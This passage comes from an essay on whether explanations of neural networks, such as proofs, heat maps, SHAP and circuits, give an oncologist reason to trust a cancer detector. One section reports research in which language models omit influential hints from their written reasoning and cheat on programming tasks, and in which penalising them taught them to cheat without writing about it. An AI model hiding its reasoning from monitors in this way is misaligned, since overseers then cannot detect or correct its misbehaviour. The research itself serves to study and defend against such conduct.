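So the proof seems to be what justifies the belief that a network is right on at least 95% of inputs, while understanding the network makes the proof feasible. Checking every input to a network that finds the largest of twenty numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average. Nobody could have proved this without some insight into how the network works. But that insight doesn't seem to be part of the evidence that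 the network works, just as the money that funds a drug trial isn't part of the evidence that the drug works.

A defender of understanding could reply that this separates the two too sharply. Someone who follows the cubic proof step by step, instead of leaving it to a computer, learns why no mixture of smaller numbers can push the network toward a wrong answer more than the worst of them could. Part of her reason for believing the theorem is then a fact about how the network works. Gross and colleagues also learned about their networks from the proofs. One simplification barely changed the bound, which implied that the direct path hardly depends on the last number.

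This reply shows that understanding the proof can justify someone's belief in the theorem, but not that anyone needs to understand it to be justified. Someone who knows only that competent people checked the proof can also have an excellent reason to believe the theorem. An internalist can accept this because that person can bring the reason to mind.

Understanding is more clearly valuable for beliefs that the theorem doesn't cover. A bound of 95% doesn't show which inputs are risky. A person who knows the algorithm would worry about the input 49, 49, 49, 50, where the largest number gets only about 53% of the attention. She could also make a reasonable guess about what a similar network would do with five numbers.

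### What a proof adds to a test

An ordinary test would give a tighter bound than the cubic proof for much less effort. For the networks that find the largest of twenty numbers, the proof guarantees an accuracy of only about 88%, while the researchers estimated an average accuracy of 99.5% by sampling. If one of these networks was right on 99.5% of 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, we could use Hoeffding's inequality to be at least 95% confident that its true accuracy was above 98%.

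Unlike a test, the proof carries no 5% chance of an unlucky sample. More importantly, it can cover changes in the inputs. The proofs divide the possible inputs into groups and establish something about each group, so the researchers can calculate a bound on performance for any mixture of those inputs, including one that an adversary chooses. A test on hospital A's scans doesn't provide such a bound for hospital B.

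(The proofs do have a small gap. They treat the networks' arithmetic as exact, whereas computers round numbers, and the researchers left the difference to future work. They expect existing methods to be able to deal with it.)

The engineer could not prove that his cancer detector finds 95% of tumours, however well he understood it, because a proof of accuracy needs a formal definition of the right answer. The largest of four numbers can be defined formally, but no formula identifies the scans that show cancer. If one existed, he could use it instead of the network. He could prove that the detector is right on a particular list of labelled scans, but he could establish the same thing by running it on them.

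He might do better to try to prove a narrower theorem, for example that no change to the stamp in the corner of a scan can alter the detector's output by more than a tiny amount. This doesn't require a definition of cancer. Proving it for every possible scan would rule out one shortcut completely, which no number of heat maps can do. The oncologist would still need other evidence that the detector finds tumours.

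### Why noise blocks larger networks

Even a narrow theorem about a large network may be too hard to prove, because small unexplained errors add up much faster in a proof than in practice. If a hundred errors of size 1 have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 10. But unless someone can show that they cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 100.

In one example, Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from a network's attention scores. The remaining error could change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. Each step up in the size of a number adds about 7 on the same scale, so this error is fairly harmless. However, they found the 1.85 figure only by multiplying out four large tables of numbers, which a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. Methods that needed less computation gave upper limits on the error of 5.67, 43, 97 and 2,732.

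The lowest of these is usable. But a limit of 97 can't rule out that the network attends more to 40 than to 50, and the method that produced it led to bounds of only about 32%. A limit of 2,732 is useless, because the scores for 0 and 63 differ by only about 440.

The researchers suspect that such errors often fail to build up for reasons that have no short explanation. If so, a person could understand everything in a network that can be explained to humans and still be unable to prove that the network works. One possible response is to settle for guarantees that rest on the unproven assumption that the noise behaves typically.

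### Addition, group operations and small language models

Later work has applied the method to networks with more complicated parts. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier researchers had described most of this algorithm, but not how a layer of 512 neurons performs one step of it. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, with one rectangle for each neuron. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the area is proportional to

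cos(k(a + b − c)),

where k is a frequency that the network has learned. This is greatest when c is the right answer.

In the network the researchers examined most closely, the rectangles differed from the true area by 3% to 5% on average. The limit they could prove without running through the inputs was between 48% and 70%. Any limit below 100% shows that the explanation has captured something, but the gap is large, and they attribute it to not fully understanding how the errors cancel. The result also concerns only one layer, not the accuracy of the whole network. That accuracy can be checked without a proof by trying all 3,481 pairs of numbers, and the network gets every pair right.

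*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that Wilson Wu and colleagues extended the approach in 2025 to networks that learn group operations, which are rules for combining things such as rotations. Again, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound with a proof of the same length.

In all these studies, people had to write the proofs by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in all of the first network's layers as a combination of simpler features. The proof follows the error in this description from one layer to the next. In simplified form:

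error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds a new error of 1, the limit after ten layers is 1,023, even if the actual error never exceeds 3.

Part of the new error comes from features that interact inside a neuron. The researchers reduced this by training crosscoders to concentrate each neuron's activity in one feature. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, these crosscoders retained about 60% of a layer's performance, compared with 10% for ordinary ones.

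The main experiments used a language model with 33 million adjustable values that writes simple stories. The researchers obtained informative bounds for single layers of neurons but not for the whole model, and they describe the procedure as "not yet practically applicable to large models". The networks for which Gross and colleagues proved a minimum accuracy have only about 10,000 adjustable values. All of these are far smaller than the large language models that people use, which have many billions. Other researchers may have extended these results since the crosscoder paper appeared in June 2026.

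### Proving that an explanation is accurate

A different kind of proof is possible for somewhat more realistic networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) studies circuits, which are small parts of a network that supposedly produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually check a circuit by running it on sample inputs, with the rest of the network switched off, and comparing its outputs with the full network's. But even if the outputs match on those samples, they may differ on inputs almost identical to them.

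Hadad and colleagues join the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. A verification program tries to prove that their outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every small change to a given image. Starting with the whole network, the method removes one component at a time and leaves it out only if the proof still succeeds.

They tried this on networks that classify handwritten digits, small photos and traffic signs, and on one that processes images for taxiing aircraft. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits that researchers would have accepted after ordinary sampling stayed close to the full network under all the small changes. All of the circuits from the new method did, as they must if the verification program is correct. The new circuits were at most about a quarter larger on average, but finding each one took between 3 and 50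 minutes instead of less than a second. The method also works only on networks that verification programs can handle, which don't yet include the most advanced models.

A proof of this kind would give the oncologist reason to believe the engineer's explanation, but no direct reason to believe that the detector works. It would show that a certain circuit behaves like the whole detector on particular scans and on slightly altered copies of them. If the detector misses a tumour on one of those scans, the circuit will very probably miss it too.

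## Checking that the explanation is accurate

Nobody can yet prove that an explanation of a large network is accurate, so the engineer has to test his explanations, just as he tests the detector. The oncologist needs to know the results of the tests on his explanations. If an explanation is accurate but she has no reason to think so, an internalist would say that it doesn't justify her in believing anything about the detector.

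A user can't judge an explanation's accuracy by looking at it. A heat map might highlight a tumour because the detector responds to the tumour, or because the mapping method highlights anything with a sharp outline. The user also can't compare the map with a correct one, since nobody has a correct one. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. They change whatever the explanation identifies as important and see whether the output changes, scramble the network and see whether the explanation changes, or build a network with a known fault and see whether the explanation reveals it.

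### Changing what supposedly matters

One way to check an explanation is to change the feature that supposedly matters, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the side markers on chest X-rays. If the engineer's explanation is that the detector responds to irregular margins, he can smooth the margins of many lesions and see whether the score falls.

If removing a feature cited by the explanation lowers the detector's score, that supports the explanation, but an unchanged score doesn't refute it. Suppose the detector flags any scan with irregular margins or a grainy texture. If a scan has both, smoothing the margins or removing the grain alone changes nothing, because the remaining feature is enough to flag the scan. The engineer has to remove both together to discover that they matter.

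Blacking out a lesion may lower the detector's output merely because the detector has never processed a scan with a black patch, so a fall does not by itself show that the detector relied on the lesion. Replacing the lesion with healthy tissue from another scan would be a fairer test.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for heat maps that don't depend on how sensible the maps look. In one, they replaced a trained network's internal values with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, until they had erased everything the network had learned, and they drew new maps at each stage. In the other, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If a method's maps stay the same in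 these tests, they can't be showing what the original network learned.

Two methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. Their maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a neural network. Since most tumours have an outline, these methods might highlight a tumour regardless of what the tumour detector was doing.

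Two other methods passed. One uses only the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, gave a mixed result. In its maps of a photo of a bird, the bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs, which indicate whether each pixel counted for or against the output, became unrelated to those in the original map almost immediately. A person looking at the maps would probably have seen the bird and missed this change.

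Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image classifier that produces its own maps, finds that the maps change a great deal, and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test doesn't support that conclusion. A program could colour the scan using random numbers seeded by the network's internal values. Its maps would change completely whenever the network changed, so it would pass the test, but they would be worthless as explanations.

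Failing the test isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images. If a photo contains only a bird, the maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight the bird because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers made images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so they knew which object each network's maps should highlight. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

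The engineer could do something similar by training one network to detect tumours and another to read the hospital's stamp in the corner of the same scans. If a method highlights the tumour in both cases, he shouldn't use it.

### Planting a fault

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately gave networks faults. In one experiment, the networks estimated a patient's age group from a hand X-ray, and the signal was a hospital's tag that they added to the training X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. Other experiments used a striped pattern or a blurred background as the signal. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to images from other classes switched more than 85% of them to the class that had carried it in training, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10%.

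The researchers tested several kinds of heat map and two other methods. One measures how much an output depends on a concept the user chooses, and the other lists the training images that most influenced an output. If the user already knew what to look for, the heat maps and the concept method could detect the tag and the stripes, but they were less effective for the blur. If the user did not know, none of the methods reliably detected the fault, partly because a tag can't show up on a heat map of an X-ray that has no tag. On such X-rays, the maps for faulty and sound networks were too similar to serve as a reliable warning. The heat maps also falsely indicated that sound networks relied on the planted signal.

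The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants were warned about possible spurious signals. No method helped the unwarned participants detect the faulty classifiers. There was evidence that only the concept method helped those who were warned, and only for visible signals.

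Someone who suspects that the tag affects a network's outputs doesn't need a heat map, because she can paste the tag onto some scans and count how many outputs change. The researchers used this test to establish which networks were faulty. In these experiments, the explanations were useful mainly to people who could have used a simpler and more reliable test, whereas the oncologist wants an explanation to reveal problems she hasn't thought of.

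Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations do contain information about unknown faults, even if people can't see it. For each planted fault, they trained 100 faulty networks and 100 sound ones to classify simple computer-generated shapes. They used explanations from 140 of these to train another network to tell whether an explanation came from a faulty network. They then tested it on explanations from the other 60, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

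| Planted fault | Judge's accuracy with heat maps | With heat maps, on images of the affected class without the fault | With lists of influential training images | With concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | 80% | 84% | 89% | 72% |
| Stripe | 83% | 90% | 88% | 71% |
| Noise | 72% | 86% | 80% | 74% |

The second column of results is the most surprising, because the judge could often tell from a network's map that the network relied on a square or a stripe, even when the image contained neither. The maps therefore differ systematically, though often not in a way people can see.

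This is a good reply to the claim that the maps are uninformative, but it doesn't help the oncologist much. The judge learned from 70 networks with the same fault it later had to detect, so somebody had to know about the fault to train the judge. If she relied on a judge like this, her justification would come from its test results, and she would be trusting one network to assess another without understanding either.

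### Why SHAP can be no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods can be no better than guessing as a guide to how an output would change if an input changed. The result applies to SHAP and integrated gradients, under these conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that the shares of credit it gives to the inputs add up to the difference between this output and the average output for a set of reference cases.
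- It is linear, meaning that if a model just adds up a separate term for each input, each input's share depends only on its own term.
- Some of the reference cases differ from the present case by more than the change we are asking about.
- The model could be any of a wide range of functions, including ones that behave alike near this case but differently elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this condition.

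For example, suppose a detector's score depends only on a lesion's density. The patient's lesion has a density of 50 and a score of 0.6, and the average score for the reference patients is 0.4. By completeness, SHAP must give density a share of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Now suppose two detectors both fit this description, but a slightly denser lesion would get a higher score from detector A and a lower score from detector B. SHAP gives density a share of 0.2 for both, so a positive share doesn't mean that more density would raise the score. Similarly, a share of zero in this example would mean only that the patient's score equals the average, and the score could still be very sensitive to density.

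The theorem concerns any rule for drawing conclusions from the shares, such as "if the share is positive, the score rises with density". It implies that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where sensitivity is the rule's chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its chance of reporting correctly that it is absent. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

Both chances are for whichever models the rule handles worst, so the theorem means that no rule is reliable for every possible model. SHAP could still be informative about the networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate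 as guessing in almost every case. LIME and methods that use the gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

The image experiment treated each pixel as a separate input, so its result counts less against the oncologist's heat maps than it seems to. She wants to know whether the detector responds to a lesion or a stamp, and a method that is useless for single pixels could still be adequate for regions.

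Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the model repeatedly. Suppose we want to know whether changing one pixel's brightness by up to 5% can change a detector's output by at least 1%, and we can assume that the output never changes faster than the brightness does. By their formula, the chance of detecting such an effect with five random changes is at least

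1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01/0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.92,

with no false alarms. For ten pixels together, a similar guarantee takes roughly 20,000 runs, because in the worst case the output responds only to a few combinations of changes. That is still practical for a small network, though it wouldn't be for every pixel in a scan.

The status of these methods has not improved much since then. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend them for debugging and initial checks but consider them insufficient for learning how a model computes its output. They add that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same output.

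Explanations that disagree can both be accurate. For example, one map may compare the scan with a black image while another compares it with an average scan. But the disagreement lets the engineer choose which explanation to show. If he tries five methods and shows the oncologist only the most reassuring map, that map is much weaker evidence than she will think, so she should ask which other methods he tried. Mattioli and colleagues mention a related danger, "fairwashed" explanations, which make an unfair model look fair.

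### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not accurately describe how they reached the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested its accuracy by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought a certain answer was correct. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so an accurate account would mention the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

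The oncologist could run the same test on a language model that writes reports on scans. If the family doctor's letter mentions a strong suspicion of cancer, she can delete that sentence and ask for a new report. If the conclusion changes but the original reasoning discussed only the lesion, the reasoning left out something that affected the conclusion.

One reply is that these hints are unusually easy to omit from written reasoning, because a model can use them without working anything out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the hints harder to use in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model needed several steps to get the answer from a hint, it nearly always wrote those steps down. Written reasoning can also be useful when it is incomplete. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a second model caught 95% of a model's attempts to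 cheat on programming tasks when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions. But they found that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to cheat without writing about it.

The accuracy of written reasoning depends on how a company trained the model, so results for one model may not hold for its successor. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports reduced monitorability, meaning it has become harder to detect misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning.

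The evidence supports drawing conclusions from what written reasoning mentions more than from what it omits. If the reasoning mentions that the doctor's suspicion settled the matter, the oncologist has a good reason to discount the report, but she learns very little about whether the letter mattered from finding no mention of it.

### Circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can change the network itself as well as its inputs. To check a circuit, they switch it off, or they leave it on and replace the activity of everything else. Barez and colleagues define two scores:

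necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the circuit / normal performance

Suppose the detector normally finds 95 of 100 tumours, and the engineer has identified a circuit that responds to irregular margins. With only this circuit active, the detector finds 90, so the circuit's sufficiency is 90/95 ≈ 0.95. With the circuit switched off, the detector still finds 85, because another circuit responds to grain. The margin circuit's necessity is only 1 − 85/95 ≈ 0.11. An engineer who measured sufficiency alone would probably tell the oncologist that the detector uses margins, and neither of them would know that it also uses grain.

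Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. The unexplained variation could be harmless noise or how the detector handles rare tumours. They recommend comparing each circuit with random parts of the network of the same size and repeating the analysis with different random seeds. They also criticise researchers for often reporting only the examples that worked.

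*Evaluating Explanations* describes two research teams that studied the same model and reached conflicting explanations that both seemed valid. It recommends favouring explanations that correctly predict new results and can't easily be adjusted to fit any outcome. If the engineer has to add an exception to his explanation after every failed prediction, the oncologist should have little confidence in it.

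He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, studied how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. They trained 30 small networks to tell whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones, and all 30 were always right. They then looked for the smallest group of internal units that carried the answer, by replacing the units' activity with activity from a different input and checking whether the output changed to the answer for that input. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. So if the engineer retrains his detector, his old explanation may not apply to the new version, even if the two are equally accurate.

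The number of experiments depends mostly on how close the claim is to being false. Suppose the claim is that a certain group of units carries the answer more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is p. Each experiment provides on average

D = p ln(p/0.9) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.1)

of evidence against the nearest alternative, a rate of exactly 90%. For a 5% risk of asserting a false claim, He and colleagues prove that the average number of experiments must be at least ln(20)/D. If p is 95%, this is about 180. If p is 91%, it is about 5,200.

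They tried their method on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion adjustable values. Each test checked a claim that some small group of attention heads (components that move information between words) was enough for a task such as naming a country's capital. Before each test, they recorded the claim and predicted how many experiments it would take. They established 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 experiments each. A common shortcut is to measure each group once on a batch of prompts and report whether any exceeds the threshold. When the best group fell half a percentage point short, this shortcut led to the wrong conclusion 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

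These results show that people can establish facts about the mechanisms of fairly large models with a known risk of error. But the facts are narrow. Showing that a group of three heads is enough doesn't rule out other groups that are also enough, and it doesn't show what the heads compute. Ruling out every smaller group takes many more experiments, between 100,000 and 300,000 for all the pairs of heads in a model. A looser claim would be more useful to the oncologist, such as that the detector depends on margins and not on grain, but nobody has established such a claim about a cancer detector this rigorously.

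He and colleagues also describe two small networks with different internal connections but identical outputs. Testing the outputs can never distinguish them, but recording a single internal unit does so in about 17 trials. The difference matters less to the oncologist than to someone who wants to know how a network computes. She needs to tell two mechanisms apart only if they would give different outputs for some of her patients' scans, because otherwise they are equally good detectors.

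### How accurate an explanation has to be

Requiring complete accuracy would rule out every explanation of a large network that a person could follow. The philosopher Will Fleisher argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that methods like LIME resemble idealised models in science. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. This is false, but the law still helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure, partly by showing that the size of the molecules hardly matters.

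*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues for a similar view of AI in science. Oh thinks an explanation can be good enough if its users openly state the limits within which it is true and test its reliability. He calls this standard bounded factivity. He compares explanations of AI systems with those given by human experts, who sometimes report reasoning that doesn't match what they paid attention to. We accept these experts' judgements because they have proved reliable, not because their explanations are complete.

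The comparison with experts supports less than Oh needs. If an expert can be reliable even when her account of her reasoning is wrong, then her reliability is a reason to trust her judgements but not her account. Similarly, good test results for a detector are no evidence that the engineer's explanation of it is accurate.

The comparison with the gas law is better, and it also shows that we need to know when an explanation fails. Scientists know roughly when the gas law fails, such as at very high pressures, because they have measured real gases. The engineer can measure how often his explanation correctly predicts the detector's output, but an average can hide the important failures. Suppose he explains that the detector flags lesions with irregular margins, and this predicts the output correctly for 97% of scans at hospital A. The other 3% carry a stamp, and the detector responds to the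 stamp instead. At hospital B, 60% of scans carry a stamp. If the explanation is wrong about all of these, it predicts only 40% of outputs correctly there and would seriously mislead an oncologist, even though it was a good simplification at hospital A.

An explanation is therefore accurate enough for a belief if knowing what it leaves out would not change that belief. The oncologist can ignore many details of the network's layers but needs to know if a stamp changes the diagnosis.

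The planted faults are a hard test for the defence of simplified explanations. Oh explicitly excludes methods that do no better than random, and he cites Bilodeau and colleagues' work as an example of how to identify them. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found that no one can know in advance whether a method will work for a given task without detailed knowledge of the model. The engineer therefore can't apply Oh's exclusion until he has tested the method on networks like his own.

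For methods that do detect some faults, we can try to state the limits that Oh requires. Judging by the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, the limits are roughly that a heat map can confirm that a model relies on a visible signal if the image contains the signal and the user already suspects that the model relies on it. Within those limits, the map may well justify a belief. But the oncologist mainly wants to rule out faults that nobody suspects, which fall outside them.

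Unlike an omission, a false alarm can't be defended as an idealisation. The ideal gas law leaves out the attraction between molecules but doesn't add a force that isn't there, whereas a map that highlights a tag the network ignores adds something false to the explanation.

The defence is stronger for scientific discovery, Oh's own subject. If a heat map leads a biologist to suspect that a feature of a cell is linked to a disease, she can test that idea on other cells, and if the map was misleading, she has lost only some time. The oncologist has the same protection only if she also tests what the explanation suggests.

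### When nobody has tested the explanation

The oncologist will often receive an explanation without any information about its accuracy. She can then allow for the possibility that it is worthless. In the example with two hospitals, there was a 70% chance that the classifier used tissue, and a method that was known to be informative raised this to 91% when it output "tissue". Suppose that she thinks the method is equally likely to be the informative one or the worthless one, which outputs "tissue" 90% of the time for good and bad classifiers alike. For a bad classifier, the probability of the output "tissue" is now 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so the probability that the classifier uses tissue rises only to

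0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.55) ≈ 0.79.

Testing the method on a single planted fault would help a lot. If the engineer trains a classifier that he knows relies on scanner marks, the informative method has an 80% chance of detecting this and the worthless one a 10% chance. If the method detects it, the odds that the method is informative rise from even to 8:1, and the 79% rises to about 88%. This is nearly as good as knowing that the method is informative, as long as the planted fault resembles the faults his real classifier might have.

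She can also lose her justification after she has formed a belief. Suppose a heat map leads her to believe that the detector responds to tumours, and she then learns that the same method highlights tumours for untrained networks. What she has learned is a defeater. The map may still be right, but it is no longer a good reason for her belief.

She can still use an untested explanation to decide what to test. If pasting a stamp onto scans changes the detector's output, she is justified in believing that the detector relies on the stamp, even if the method that produced the explanation is usually wrong.

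## Telling understanding from the feeling of understanding

Suppose the engineer has tested his explanation and found it accurate. The detector flags lesions with irregular margins, and he uses diagrams and a few examples to show the oncologist how it does this. She says it makes perfect sense. The explanation gives her a reason to believe something about how well the detector works if she has understood it, but not if she only feels that she has. Even then, she might be justified in taking the engineer's word for it.

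### Is the feeling a guide to anything?

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that the sense of understanding is just a kind of confidence, and that confidence is a poor guide to truth. The alchemists surely had this sense, and so did the ancient doctor Galen when he attributed melancholy to black bile. Trout thinks the feeling does harm because it leads people to stop looking for a better explanation.

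His evidence comes mainly from psychology. In a 1977 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people which causes of death were most common in the US, and what odds they would give that their answers were correct. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right about 99% of the time, but they were right only 73% of the time. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time, so they made at least a thousand times as many mistakes as their odds implied. Physicists, economists and demographers have also been overconfident about questions in their own fields.

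In these figures, people were right more often when they were extremely confident than when they were very confident, so their confidence carried some information. In a 2009 chapter, *Reliability and the Sense of Understanding*, the philosopher Stephen Grimm argued that the sense of understanding can be reliable if a person's background beliefs are accurate. On this view, Ptolemy's astronomy felt right to him because it fitted his other beliefs, and the fault was in those beliefs. Trout accepts that the feeling seems to track the truth when people have a good theory, but wonders whether it then contributes anything.

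If Grimm is right, the oncologist's feeling of understanding deserves more weight on some questions than on others. Her beliefs about tumours are mostly accurate, so if it seems right to her that irregular margins suggest cancer, they probably do. She knows much less about neural networks. The engineer's explanation may feel right to her mainly because it describes what she would do herself, which is no evidence that she understands what the network does.

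Henk de Regt agrees with Trout that the feeling of understanding is not the same as understanding, though he is sometimes grouped with Grimm as a defender of the feeling. De Regt's *Discussion note* (2004) objects instead to the view, which he attributed to Trout, that understanding has no role in the pursuit of knowledge. Trout replied that de Regt had misread him, since he had rejected only counterfeit understanding. Neither philosopher would accept that the oncologist understands just because she says she does.

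An internalist could say that the feeling of understanding gives a person a reason to believe that she understands, because she is aware of the feeling. But that reason is easy to defeat. Once she learns how often people wrongly feel that they understand something, she needs better evidence.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Trout extrapolates from questions of fact, such as common causes of death, to explanations. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied explanations directly in 2002, using a procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. They taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and asked them to rate how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip or a can opener. The participants then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation for each of four of these things and rated their understanding again.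 They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and gave further ratings.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to write the explanations than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta, so the drop in ratings probably didn't happen just because any test makes people more modest. This difference also suggests that Trout's figures, if anything, understate the problem for explanations. Later researchers have found the illusion in children and in experts.

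One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker. They want to know which buttons to press, not how radio waves work. An oncologist who can load a scan, read the score and print the report may count this as understanding the detector.

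Easy access to answers is another possible cause. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know what they could quickly look up with a search engine or an AI system. If the oncologist has a chatbot that answers questions about the detector, she may think she understands the detector even if she couldn't answer those questions without the chatbot.

In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of AI give people an illusion of understanding. They showed a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP explanations to non-technical users, 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online. The users had to work out how the model behaved in general from explanations of single outputs, and their sense of understanding fell when the researchers tested how well they understood the model. The display is now dated, but any local explanation still leaves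 users to infer the model's general behavior themselves.

A clear presentation can make the problem worse. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. They follow what they can see and assume they also understand the mechanism beneath it. A heat map on a scan seems very likely to have this effect. The oncologist can see at once where the colour is, but the map doesn't show what the network does with that region.

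### Explanations without content

Some explanations satisfy people even though they explain nothing. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone approach people at a photocopier and ask to go first. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. But with twenty pages, the empty reason worked no better than none (24% in both cases), while claiming to be in a rush still helped (42%).

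In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues ran a similar test with prototype software that recommended meals. They divided 30 people into three groups. One got no explanations, one got real explanations, and one got explanations that contained no information. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. A study this small could easily miss a real difference, so it is only suggestive. The photocopier results also offer some hope that people read more carefully when a mistake would have consequences for them. But an oncologist who processes sixty scans in a day may come to give each explanation as little attention as people gave a request to copy five pages.

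Longer explanations can also be more persuasive. In experiments that Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025, people read language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with the models' explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. People's estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, as measured by its internal probabilities.

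The models in those experiments, such as GPT-4o, are now obsolete, and newer ones may express doubt differently. The explanations were also about the models' answers, whereas the engineer's explanation is about the system. Still, mistaking length for quality is the reader's error, and a newer model doesn't correct it.

Such results make it hard to draw conclusions from how much people say they trust a system. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?* (2025), Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. This is more favourable than the mixed findings of the 2021 review, but the correlation doesn't show whether people trusted a system more because they understood an explanation or merely because they received one.

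The questionnaires may not always measure trust either. Peters and Visser describe an influential account on which trust requires a person to recognise some risk, and someone who recognises none is merely confident. A volunteer who rates a cancer detector in a laboratory, with no patient to harm, may be reporting confidence when the researchers think they are measuring trust.

### Understanding as an ability

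In *Conceptualizing Understanding in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), Timo Speith and colleagues argue for a better approach. They think researchers should describe understanding in terms of specific, measurable abilities, and that the abilities required depend on the situation. The engineer needs to be able to change the detector's behaviour when it goes wrong. The oncologist doesn't, but she should be able to recognise a scan on which it is likely to fail. Asking whether someone understands the detector is therefore too vague until we have settled what they need to be able to do.

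Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives an example of knowledge that falls short of understanding. Someone who has heard many times that greenhouse gases are warming the earth knows why it is warming, but can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after a volcanic eruption as large as Krakatoa's. Páez concludes that this person doesn't understand why the earth is warming. Similarly, the oncologist may know that the detector responds to irregular margins but not know what it would do with a harmless scar that has a ragged edge.

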